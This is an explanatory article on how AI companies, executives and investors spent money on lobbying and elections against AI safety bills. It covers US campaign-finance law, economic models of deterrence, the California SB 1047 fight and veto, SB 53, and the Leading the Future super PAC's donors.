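# Industry political spending against AI safety legislation and its sponsors

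## How companies can spend against a bill or its sponsor

AI safety legislation consists of bills that require developers of frontier models, the most capable and most expensively trained AI models of their time, to plan for, test for, disclose or answer for severe harms. Since 2024, AI companies, their executives and their investors have spent money in American politics to stop or weaken such bills. They began with lobbying, notably against California's SB 1047, and from 2025 they also paid for election campaigns. The best-known campaign opposed Alex Bores, a New York State assembly member who sponsored the state's RAISE Act and then ran for Congress. Other AI money, including money from the developer Anthropic, has gone to groups that favour stricter rules. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), a report by the public broadcaster NPR that was current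 to July 14, put the spending of AI-focused super PACs on congressional races at $43.3 million. That figure covers both camps and comes from OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. (Anthropic is a financial supporter of NPR.)

American law treats political money differently depending on who pays, who receives it and whether the payer works with a candidate. In the AI cases, it is easy to misidentify the payer. A company's treasury, an executive's own fortune and a venture capital firm's funds are separate sources, so a donation from OpenAI's president or from a firm that holds OpenAI shares is not a donation from OpenAI.

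### The legal means and what the public learns of them

Lobbying means paying people to influence officials directly, for example by meeting a committee's staff, proposing amendments or asking a governor for a veto. Federal law does not cap spending on it. The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires a report within 20 days of the end of each quarter, listing the amount spent and the subjects and bills covered. The reports do not break spending down by bill, so outsiders cannot tell how much a company spent fighting any one of them. WYSU reported that Issue One, a group that wants less money in politics, used the federal reports to count $50.9 million of lobbying in 2025 by OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together. That total includes the four companies' lobbying of Congress on all other subjects. States keep separate registers for lobbying in their capitals and set their own deadlines. California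 collects reports quarterly, and New York collects them every two months.

Direct contributions go to a candidate's own campaign and are tightly limited. A corporation may not give treasury money to a federal candidate, but it may set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary gifts from employees and shareholders. Most such PACs may give a candidate up to $5,000 per election. An executive may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election from personal funds in the 2025–26 cycle. The primary and the general election count separately, which doubles both figures. Campaigns must name donors who give more than $200. Some states have looser rules. California, for example, lets companies give directly to state candidates, within limits.

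The large sums in the AI cases are independent expenditures, which pay for advertisements, mail and texts that urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate. The spender may not coordinate this spending with any candidate's campaign. Two court rulings in 2010 removed the limits on it.

In January 2010, the Supreme Court struck down two federal bans on corporate political spending in *Citizens United v. FEC*. According to a case summary by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), federal law had barred corporations from using treasury money for broadcasts that named a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election, and for any message that expressly urged a candidate's election or defeat. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, wanted to pay cable companies to offer its film about Hillary Clinton free on demand within 30 days of the 2008 presidential primaries.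 The Court relied on a distinction from an older case, *Buckley v. Valeo*. The government may limit gifts to candidates because a gift can be part of a bargain, but spending that no candidate controls carries less of that danger. The majority went further and held that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". It also rejected the argument that government may restrain corporate speech because corporate wealth distorts debate.

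Five of the nine justices joined that part of the ruling, according to USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition*. Eight joined the part that upheld disclosure requirements. The ruling left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Constitutionality of Regulating Corporate Expenditures* (2010) noted that companies would still need a PAC to make such gifts. Because the decision rests on the First Amendment, it also limits state election law.

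Companies could now spend without limit, but federal law still capped gifts to a group that pooled other people's money at $5,000. SpeechNow.org, an association that planned to make only independent expenditures, sued, and in March 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favor. According to the FEC, the court reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, gifts to a group that does nothing else cannot corrupt either. The ruling concerned gifts from individuals, and the commission extended it to companies and unions that July in an advisory opinion. These decisions led to the super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend any amount on independent expenditures but may not contribute to candidates.

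Super PACs must register and name their donors in regular reports, which most file monthly or quarterly in an election year. They must report spending of $10,000 or more on a race within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before an election they must report spending of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. Voters can therefore learn within a day or two that a super PAC has attacked a candidate, but if the super PAC is new, they may not learn who paid for the attack until after they have voted.

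Issue nonprofits, organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, disclose the least. They may spend on elections as long as that is not their main activity. Their yearly tax returns are public but omit donors' names, and they usually have to name only donors who gave for election spending. They may also give to a super PAC, whose report then lists the nonprofit but not its donors. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports, for example, that Public First Action, a pro-regulation nonprofit with several PACs attached, does not disclose its donors. The public knows of Anthropic's $20 million gift to the group because Anthropic announced it. A spokesman said the money was restricted to educating the public about AI policy.

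*The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) also identifies charitable giving, public advocacy, political connections and employee mobilisation as channels of influence. Much of this activity does not appear in campaign-finance reports.

### Why a primary in a safe seat matters

In a safe seat, one party wins nearly every general election, so whoever wins its primary almost always takes office. Bores ran in such a district, and WYSU said the Democratic primary there would likely decide who took the seat.

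Primaries favour outside spenders for several reasons. Fewer people vote in them than in November, so each persuaded voter makes up a larger share of the total. The candidates share a party label, so voters can't use it to tell them apart, and many voters know little about any of them. In a general election, party loyalty would limit the effect of the same advertisement. Because the spender's aim is to defeat one candidate, it can back any rival, and donors from both parties can contribute without affecting which party controls the legislature.

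This spending doesn't guarantee a result. Heavy spending against an obscure candidate can make them famous, and in a crowded field it is hard to predict which candidate an attack will help.

### Persuading officials, persuading voters and deterrence

Companies can spend money on lobbying officials directly. Scholars have described lobbying as an exchange of favours and as persuasion. A third account treats it as a subsidy, in which lobbyists supply information, vote counts and drafting work to legislators who already agree with them but lack the staff to act. On this account, a company gains most by lobbying its allies and little by lobbying the committed sponsor of a bill it opposes.

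Independent expenditures are meant to influence voters, and the advertisements need not mention the policy at stake. If the sponsor loses the seat, the company has removed one vote and one advocate, a modest return on millions of dollars. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the technology industry, told WYSU that a single junior member of Congress would probably have little effect on AI regulation. She thought a major purpose of the spending was to send a message to other candidates.

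White was describing deterrence, meaning spending against one legislator to change what others are willing to do. She inferred the motive from the outside. Economists have formally analyzed whether such a strategy could work.

### The theory of deterrence

Researchers have asked why interest groups spend so little on campaign contributions relative to what they gain from policy. Chamon and Kaplan (2013), in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions*, cite the American sugar industry, which gained more than $1 billion from federal protection in 1998, while its PACs contributed $2.8 million over the two-year election cycle. One explanation, set out by Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, is that contributions do not buy much, since a single donation has only a weak link to a candidate's prospects or a legislator's decisions.

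Chamon and Kaplan argue that interest groups get most of their influence from money they never spend. Suppose a group offers a candidate $2,000 for her support and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. If she refused, she would lose the $2,000 and her opponent would gain $10,000. The group therefore spends $2,000 for support that would cost $12,000 without the threat.

An interest group can also use the same unspent money to threaten more than one politician. Eleven sugar PACs each held at least $10,000 in reserve, the most a PAC could give one candidate over a primary and a general election. Every winner of a House seat therefore faced the possibility that these PACs would give an opponent $110,000. Across 435 seats, those threats totaled about $48 million, while sugar PACs actually gave House candidates $1.2 million. The 2010 rulings removed the limit on how much a group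 could threaten to spend, because the $10,000 cap doesn't apply to independent expenditures. Chamon and Kaplan conclude that the rulings must increase interest groups' influence, though a large group's visible spending might fall.

The paper's evidence is indirect. If gifts were simple purchases, a group should give to both candidates in a very close race. But in House elections from 1984 to 1990, PACs that gave to both parties almost never gave to both candidates in the same race. Even where the winner took 51 percent or less of the two-party vote, only 7.4 percent of these PACs' money went into gifts that offset each other. This fits the theory but does not show anyone making a threat, and the paper concedes that explicit threats are hard to document. It also notes that groups often punish incumbents in primaries, which its model leaves out.

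*Capture by Threat* (Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2003) shows that when pressure groups can harass policymakers, honest and able leaders may adopt bad policies. Di Tella told ProMarket that he had known good people in government who took no money and still could not deliver good regulation.

Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2006), in *Plata o Plomo?*, combine threats with payments. Let *w* be the official's salary, *b* the payment on offer, *c* what it costs the official to do the favour (in conscience or in risk) and *p* the harm from punishment. The official gives in when

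*w* + *b* − *c* ≥ *w* − *p*, that is, when *b* ≥ *c* − *p*.

Each unit of threatened harm lowers the necessary payment by one unit. If *b* is zero, meaning nobody offers a bribe or a contribution, the official still gives in whenever *p* is at least as large as *c*. This case is closest to AI politics, where the spending at issue is lawful, and the punishments in the model include paid negative advertising. In the model, threats also make public office less attractive, so fewer able people seek it.

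Both the 2003 and the 2006 models assume that the official believes the threat, even though punishing him after he refuses costs the group money and does not secure the favour. *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2005) explains why he might believe it. It models a group that deals with a series of officials, such as an industry lobby that seeks permits region by region. Officials do not know whether the group always retaliates. Punishing a refusal makes later officials more cautious, while letting one pass shows them that the group does not always retaliate, so its threats stop working. In one numerical case with ten officials, the group would be certain to punish a refusal by any of the first six. All ten give in, and the group never has to pay for a punishment. The threat weakens near the end of the series, because few officials remain for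 the group's reputation to influence.

### A worked example

A legislator deciding whether to sponsor a bill can estimate the expected drop in her chance of re-election. She multiplies the probability that a hostile group will target her for sponsoring it by how much her chance of re-election would fall if the group did. All figures below are invented.

| Situation | Chance that the group targets a sponsor | Loss in chance of re-election if it does | Expected cost |
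|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign so far | 10% | 20 points | 2 points |
| After a targeted sponsor loses | 30% | 30 points | 9 points |
| After a targeted sponsor wins | 30% | 5 points | 1.5 points |

Suppose 200 legislators in various states would each accept a 5-point risk to sponsor a safety bill, and at first all of them are willing to do so. Then the group spends $10 million against a single sponsor, who loses. The other 199 raise both of their estimates, which brings the expected risk to 9 points, and none of them goes ahead. Campaigns against all 200 would have cost $2 billion.

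Other legislators will see sponsorship as riskier if they believe the spending caused the sponsor's defeat, even if she lost for unrelated reasons. A failed campaign can make sponsorship look safer than before, as in the last row, and a sponsor who gains votes from the attack benefits from having sponsored the bill.

The risk to each legislator also depends on how many campaigns the group can afford. If it can afford ten and all 200 legislators act together, each has a 5 percent chance of being attacked. Even if an attack causes a 30-point loss, the expected loss is only 1.5 points. A legislator who acts alone may be almost certain to be attacked, with an expected loss close to 30 points, so the threat is greatest for whoever acts first.

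### What the theory cannot show

Bills that legislators never introduce leave no record, and neither do clauses that a sponsor drops from a draft before anyone else reads it. If few safety bills appear after a sponsor's defeat, legislators may fear that a group will spend against them too, but they may also have doubted the policy, waited for Congress to act or turned to other subjects. Spending totals do not settle the question, since a group would probably spend little both if money had little influence and if its threats worked so well that it rarely had to carry them out.

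Researchers can look for partial evidence by comparing the bills that legislators introduce before and after a prominent race, preferably with a control group of legislators whom the spender could not plausibly reach. They can also ask legislators directly, but the answers would need careful interpretation, because a politician has reason to deny having been frightened off a bill and a sponsor short of votes has reason to blame industry money.

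## California's SB 1047: the lobbying campaign of 2024

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The legislature passed it in late August. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The AI industry had not yet formed its super PACs, so opponents relied on letters, hired lobbyists and public argument.

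### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. The cost included only the market price of the computing power, not salaries or data. The term also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million.

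The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage. The term also covered harm on that scale caused by a model acting with little human supervision, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

Under the bill, before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build in the ability to shut it down and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess the model and keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that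 posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. Operators of large computing clusters had to check who was buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers and included plans for a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

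The attorney general could sue for damages, court orders and civil penalties. The penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. They applied only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety.

### How the amendments changed it

The early drafts went further. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that the March version already called for safeguards, a new state oversight body and a public computing cluster. That version had no dollar threshold; lawmakers added the $100 million threshold in June.

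The larger changes came in August. Until then, the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose an unreasonable risk, required a senior officer to certify the risks under penalty of perjury, and created a Frontier Model Division to oversee the system. The amendments replaced reasonable assurance with "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases, and required only an ordinary signed statement instead of a sworn one. They replaced the division with a nine-member board inside an existing agency and restricted the largest penalties to cases of actual harm or imminent danger. They also added the $10 million floor for fine-tuning.

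Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July, including the removal of penalties that applied before any harm had occurred. The scientist and author Gary Marcus told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that the bill had been "watered down" and that its value was mainly symbolic. The amendments are the clearest effect of lobbying on the bill, although most of its opponents continued to oppose it.

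### Who opposed the bill, and how

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, ran the most visible campaign. By its own count, the firm held stakes in nearly 100 AI developers. One was OpenAI, according to *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* in Transformer, a newsletter that supported SB 1047. The firm launched a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter that Californians could send to their representatives. It also hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist, according to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*. On 2 August its chief legal officer sent Wiener a 14-page letter (Andreessen Horowitz, 2024), which remains the fullest statement of the legal case against the bill. Martin Casado, a partner who had campaigned against the bill, told Fortune (2024) after the veto that a venture capitalist like him clearly had a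 bias, and that he was tired of investors leading the debate on regulation.

Y Combinator, which funds and coaches start-ups and owned a stake in OpenAI, organised a letter from start-up founders. In July it hosted an event where founders questioned Wiener. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, made a surprise appearance there to attack the bill. Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) described the event and named three wealthy investors among the bill's opponents: Marc Andreessen, Y Combinator's head Garry Tan, and Ron Conway, a longtime donor in San Francisco politics.

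Meta, Google and Microsoft sent lawmakers long letters in which they said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, Local News Matters (2024) reported. Meta's letter, its first public statement on the bill, came in late June. In it, the company told Newsom's staff and key legislators that the proposal "fundamentally misunderstands" AI, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). Meta had a particular stake because it publishes its Llama models for anyone to download and modify. An Assembly committee's analysis that summer listed Google as opposed unless the bill changed, and IBM as opposed outright.

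OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento in spring 2024, KQED reported, and came out against the bill on 21 August. In its letter (OpenAI, 2024), the company supported the goal of safe development but argued that Congress should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, since OpenAI disputed none of the testing or planning duties, but it did object to state officials enforcing rules about weapons of mass destruction. DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024) reported that two former OpenAI researchers criticised the company's position in a public letter.

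Companies could also oppose the bill through trade groups, without signing anything themselves. TechNet, the Consumer Technology Association and Chamber of Progress all lobbied against it. Chamber of Progress called the bill "based on science fiction fantasies", Pluribus News reported. It also released an AI-generated rock song to ask Newsom for a veto, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for a veto too, in *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024). The newsletter Transformer found that every major AI company, including Anthropic, either lobbied against the bill directly or belonged to a group that did. It acknowledged that membership is weak evidence of a company's own view.

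The bill's opponents in Congress were Democrats from California. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener, to Newsom and to the speaker of the state Assembly, and contacted other lawmakers before a key vote. On 15 August she and seven colleagues (Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa) urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker and a Newsom ally, then issued her own statement against the bill. OpenAI's letter cited Lofgren and Pelosi in support of its position.

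Transformer called Google "a major donor" to Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna. Any such money had to come from Google's PAC or its employees, not from its treasury. The donations show a relationship between the lawmakers and the company, but not that the money led to the letter. Silicon Valley companies also employ many of the lawmakers' constituents.

### What the lobbying filings show

California's filings, like the federal reports, do not break down a company's spending by bill, so the 2024 totals give only a loose upper limit on what each company spent against SB 1047.

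| Company | Period in 2024 | Reported lobbying | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google and Meta together | January–June | Nearly $800,000 | SB 1047 and dozens of other policies |
| Google | July–September | $10.7 million | More than 30 bills, the governor's office and state agencies |
| Amazon | July–September | More than $918,000 | All its state lobbying |
| Meta | July–September | Nearly $366,000 | All its state lobbying |

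The first row comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* and the others from CalMatters (2024). Google's third-quarter figure was nearly 90 times what it had spent in the same quarter of 2023, but most of it had nothing to do with AI safety. Google gave $9.75 million of the total to two groups that ran advertisements against bills that would have made large platforms pay for news. The California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million, and a technology trade group, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, received the other $7 million. That left about $950,000 for everything else. Wiener told CalMatters that Google's lobbying on SB 1047 "was not a tidal wave of activity" and that the company had been more active online.

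Google also gave $107,500 to 39 legislators and the lieutenant governor on 13 September, while the bill awaited Newsom's decision. The legislators had already voted, and Newsom was not among the recipients.

CalMatters and the Los Angeles Times gave no lobbying totals for Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator or OpenAI, which were among the bill's most prominent opponents. Even complete totals would leave out much of the campaign, because an investor can attack a bill on a podcast or call a governor he knows without spending anything that would appear in a filing.

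### Checking the disputed claims against the text

Y Combinator claimed in a letter that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". No version of the bill made that a crime. The claim seems to be based on the sworn certificate in the earlier text. Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that officers would have to guess at the size of uncertain risks and might face prosecution if they left out some remote danger. Their lawyers would tell them to list everything, the firm wrote, which would make the certificates useless. But the firm also conceded that perjury requires purposeful conduct, and an officer who only fails to foresee a misuse does not meet that standard. After August, the bill no longer required an oath and gave the attorney general only civil remedies, which made the question moot.

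Andreessen Horowitz argued that many AI start-ups had raised well over $100 million to train models, that the fine-tuning rule had no dollar minimum, and that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law. But a start-up that raises $100 million has not necessarily spent that much on computing for a single model. The fine-tuning rule also had a computing minimum, and by the firm's own count only about three existing models had used that much computing in total. Under the final text, a company that modified someone else's covered model would have become a developer with legal duties only if it passed both the computing minimum and a $10 million minimum. Regulators could have changed the computing minimums from 2027, but not the dollar minimums.

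The bill could still have affected small companies that build products on a large developer's model. They might have paid more for the model, or lost access to it if a court ordered a shutdown. A few start-ups, including OpenAI, were also rich enough for the bill to cover them directly.

Critics of the shutdown rule had a valid objection to its wording. Developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, and the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li warned in *Fortune* that a "kill switch" would devastate open-source AI. Andreessen Horowitz noted that the earlier definition limited the duty to copies "controlled by a developer" for derivatives but not for covered models themselves. The final text applies that limit to both. Lovely and a co-author, both supporters of the bill, said in the article *Lies and deception* that Wiener had never intended the wider meaning. They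 also pointed out that Li's article did not disclose Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her company.

SB 1047's rules on release would have created more legal risk for the largest open models than for comparable closed ones. A developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor modified versions of it caused critical harm. A company can block dangerous users from a model it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall a model it has published. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Roll Call (*Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill*) that the bill would make a developer answerable for what others later did with its model. The bill reduced this extra risk but did not eliminate it. It excluded harms from information that people could easily find elsewhere, and it made a company that did expensive fine-tuning responsible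 for the result.

Two smaller claims also conflict with the bill's final text. Andreessen Horowitz warned that competitors could obtain companies' secrets through public records requests, but the final bill exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests. According to *Lies and deception*, the eight House members wrote that the bill forced companies to follow voluntary guidance from a federal standards agency. The final text directed developers to "consider" that guidance.

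### The stronger objections

The House members argued that methods for testing dangerous capabilities were "still in their infancy", so developers and auditors would have no settled standard to follow. They added that the bill focused on extreme scenarios and neglected harms already happening, such as disinformation and non-consensual deepfakes. Supporters could reply that developers would write their own protocols and that OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised the White House they would do this kind of testing. That reply works for planning and disclosure but is less convincing on liability, because a developer could follow its protocol and still not know whether a jury would find its care reasonable.

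OpenAI argued for federal regulation on grounds of expertise and consistency. It said that federal agencies know about weapons and have access to intelligence, and that states would compete with them for the few people qualified to do the work. It also said that decisions about open models affect export controls and investment rules, which are federal matters. The bill partly allowed for this by yielding to any conflicting federal law and to the terms of federal contracts. Wiener answered that Congress had not acted. Transformer called a federal law a "pipe dream" because of Republican opposition.

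Andreessen Horowitz raised two constitutional objections. Courts can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits, and the firm claimed that SB 1047 had heavy costs and almost no benefits for California. States also generally may not legislate beyond their borders, and the firm noted that the bill was not limited to developers doing business in the state. Because of the veto, no court ruled on either argument.

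Opponents also objected to regulating how models were trained. American law usually governs software when companies sell it or when someone misuses it, and building a bioweapon or attacking a power grid was already a crime. Andreessen Horowitz argued that rules on training would slow research and drive developers out of the state without strengthening the bans on those crimes. It noted that Apple and Meta had held back AI products from the European Union because of regulation there. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, replied that a terrorist group would ignore California's rules on using a model, so the law had to apply to the company that built it. The two sides disagreed about whether frontier models would add much to what attackers could already do, and neither could settle the question in 2024.

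### Who supported it

Three groups officially backed Wiener's bill: the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that contributed the idea of CalCompute. Pirate Wires, which opposed the bill, reported that Dan Hendrycks, who leads the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company selling AI safety compliance services. The bill might have brought such a company customers. Astral Codex Ten wrote that Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of AI company equity after critics raised the conflict of interest.

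The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The company employees told Newsom that the requirements were feasible. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed the bill. More than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking Newsom to approve it.

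Anthropic took an intermediate position. In July it said it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. On 21 August, the same day as OpenAI's letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that the company was not certain of this. Astral Codex Ten described this as support, although the letter did not formally endorse the bill. Anthropic also had its own interests at stake, because the bill would have covered its models. But it already published a safety policy of the kind the bill required, so complying might have cost it less than it would have cost some of its rivals.

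Polls showed public support for the bill, but the results depended on the wording. Transformer cited a poll in which 77 percent of Californians approved, and Fortune (2024) reported that a national YouGov poll found nearly 80 percent in favour. Astral Codex Ten reported a narrower margin, 62 to 25 percent, in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. That poll is the best measure of the three, though few respondents are likely to have known much about the bill.

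### Why Newsom vetoed it

Newsom wrote in his veto message that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous (quoted in GZERO Media). He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. He promised new legislation and named Li among the experts who would advise him.

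The first reason puzzled the bill's supporters, because opponents had complained that the bill would reach too many small developers and hardly anyone had asked for it to cover more. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the message was a pretext and that Newsom had given in to rich donors. In 2021, three years before the veto, Conway had given $200,000 of his own money to Newsom's campaign against a recall, and several other technology executives and investors had each given more than $100,000 of theirs. Catie Stewart, a consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors was "a scary thing" for a governor who might run for president. That would be deterrence as described in the earlier models, which requires no explicit threat. Transformer wrote that Conway had "seemingly" threatened Wiener's career over the bill, but a heavily hedged opinion article is weak evidence.

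Others thought Newsom simply agreed with the industry. He was mayor of San Francisco earlier in the technology boom, and he had already vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy self-driving trucks. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in the city's politics, pointed to the budget, because California's income tax revenue rises and falls with the technology industry. Pelosi's opposition also mattered. Many observers thought she was trying to hold back Wiener, who later ran for her seat in Congress, because her daughter might compete with him for the seat.

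Newsom did not always yield to technology companies. In the same session, he signed 17 other AI bills and, over the opposition of Chamber of Progress, a law restricting addictive social media feeds for children. He may have been more willing to resist the industry on children's safety than on a bill aimed at the state's most promising new business.

Newsom gave the most direct evidence that lobbying mattered. Days before the veto, he described SB 1047 as a bill where the outcome "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times. He may have been exaggerating, but the remark suggests that he was undecided and that access to him mattered. Supporters had access too, and KQED reported that both sides lobbied his office heavily. Nothing on the public record shows that a particular donation, lobbyist or conversation led to the veto. Since Newsom had long favoured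 the industry, he might well have vetoed the bill without the campaign.

### SB 53

Newsom's expert group published its report in June 2025. It recommended that the state focus on transparency, whistleblower protections and incident reporting. Wiener built those ideas into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (final text) | SB 53 |
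|---|---|---|
| Models or developers covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties for those earning over $500 million a year |
| Safety plan | Write, publish and follow one | Write, publish and follow one |
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care, and no release if the risk is unreasonable | None beyond the company's own published plan |
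| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalties | 10 to 30 percent of the cost of training computing | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and the plan for CalCompute. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the checks on customers of computing clusters and the Board of Frontier Models. A company must disclose how it manages catastrophic risks and can face a penalty for breaking its own plan, but the law sets no standard for how safe the plan must be. The bill left out most of the provisions that had drawn the heaviest opposition in 2024. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

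Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that he objected less to which developers SB 1047 covered than to what it required of them. SB 53's main duties apply to an even narrower group than SB 1047's would have, only developers with both a very large model and very large revenue. If his chief worry in 2024 had been that small models would escape regulation, he would have had the same reason to veto SB 53.

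## Leading the Future and Meta's political committees

In August 2025, some of the investors who had opposed SB 1047 started an election fund called Leading the Future. They modeled it on Fairshake, the super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections.

### The cryptocurrency model

Cryptocurrency companies and investors, including Coinbase, Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, financed Fairshake. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for The Intercept, describes how the industry built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who opposed the rules it wanted, and spent on allies and possible allies in both parties. The progressive news site Common Dreams put the whole industry's 2024 election spending at $245 million, a figure that covers more than Fairshake.

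Fairshake's first prominent target was Katie Porter, a Democratic member of the House running for the Senate in California. The group spent about $10 million against her before the March 2024 primary. Its advertisements accused her of misleading voters about corporate donations and did not mention cryptocurrency. Porter finished third, behind Adam Schiff, who later won the seat, and the Republican Steve Garvey. Schiff had much more money than Porter and ran advertisements that raised Garvey's profile among Republicans, so she might have lost even without Fairshake's attacks.

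In Ohio, a Fairshake affiliate spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno unseat Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Senate committee that handled many cryptocurrency bills. Most of the money paid for ads that praised Moreno and did not mention the industry. Brown lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11, so he seems to have run well ahead of his party, and Ohio's partisan lean could explain his defeat. Fairshake's Democratic affiliate spent about $10 million each on Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, who both led in most polls and won.

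SiliconANGLE (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's success in defeating sceptics and electing people who later helped pass laws the industry liked. Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt became the new group's two leaders. Vlasto, a strategist and spokesman for Fairshake, had worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. Moffatt ran digital operations for Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and heads a Republican consulting firm. Fortune (2025) reported that the group would start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio, and help counter the case for regulation made by researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

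### Who pays for Leading the Future

Leading the Future announced a $100 million fund at its launch. Its first FEC report, covering 15 August to 31 December 2025, shows receipts of $50.3 million and spending of $11.0 million, with $39.3 million left. By 31 March 2026, it had raised $75.5 million in total, nearly all of it from four people, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which draws on FEC filings.

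| Donor | Total to 31 March 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Personal |
| Ben Horowitz, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz | $25 million | Personal |
| Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI | $12.5 million | Personal |
| Anna Brockman, his wife | $12.5 million | Personal |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | $100,000 | Company |

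The filings list OpenAI as Greg Brockman's employer, which donors must state, but not as a donor. Critics often fail to distinguish companies from the people who work for them. For example, *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026), a press release from the advocacy group The Tech Oversight Project, attributes the funding to three companies. Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale and chief executive Alex Karp do appear in Common Dreams' list of principal backers. But by the end of March, everyone other than the two investors and the Brockmans had given the main committee only about half a million dollars in total.

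Andreessen Horowitz's contributions are harder to separate from those of its founders. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* attributed the $25 million received in the first quarter of 2026 to the firm and its founders together, while Transformer's tracker lists only the founders. The distinction matters less than at OpenAI because the founders control the firm and share in its profits.

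OpenAI may still have helped plan the group. The Washington Times' *Leading the Future*, which takes its account from Wikipedia, says that Collin McCune, the head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, held talks before the launch. This evidence is thin, and it does not show that OpenAI donated. But the filings cannot rule out a company gift to the network's nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

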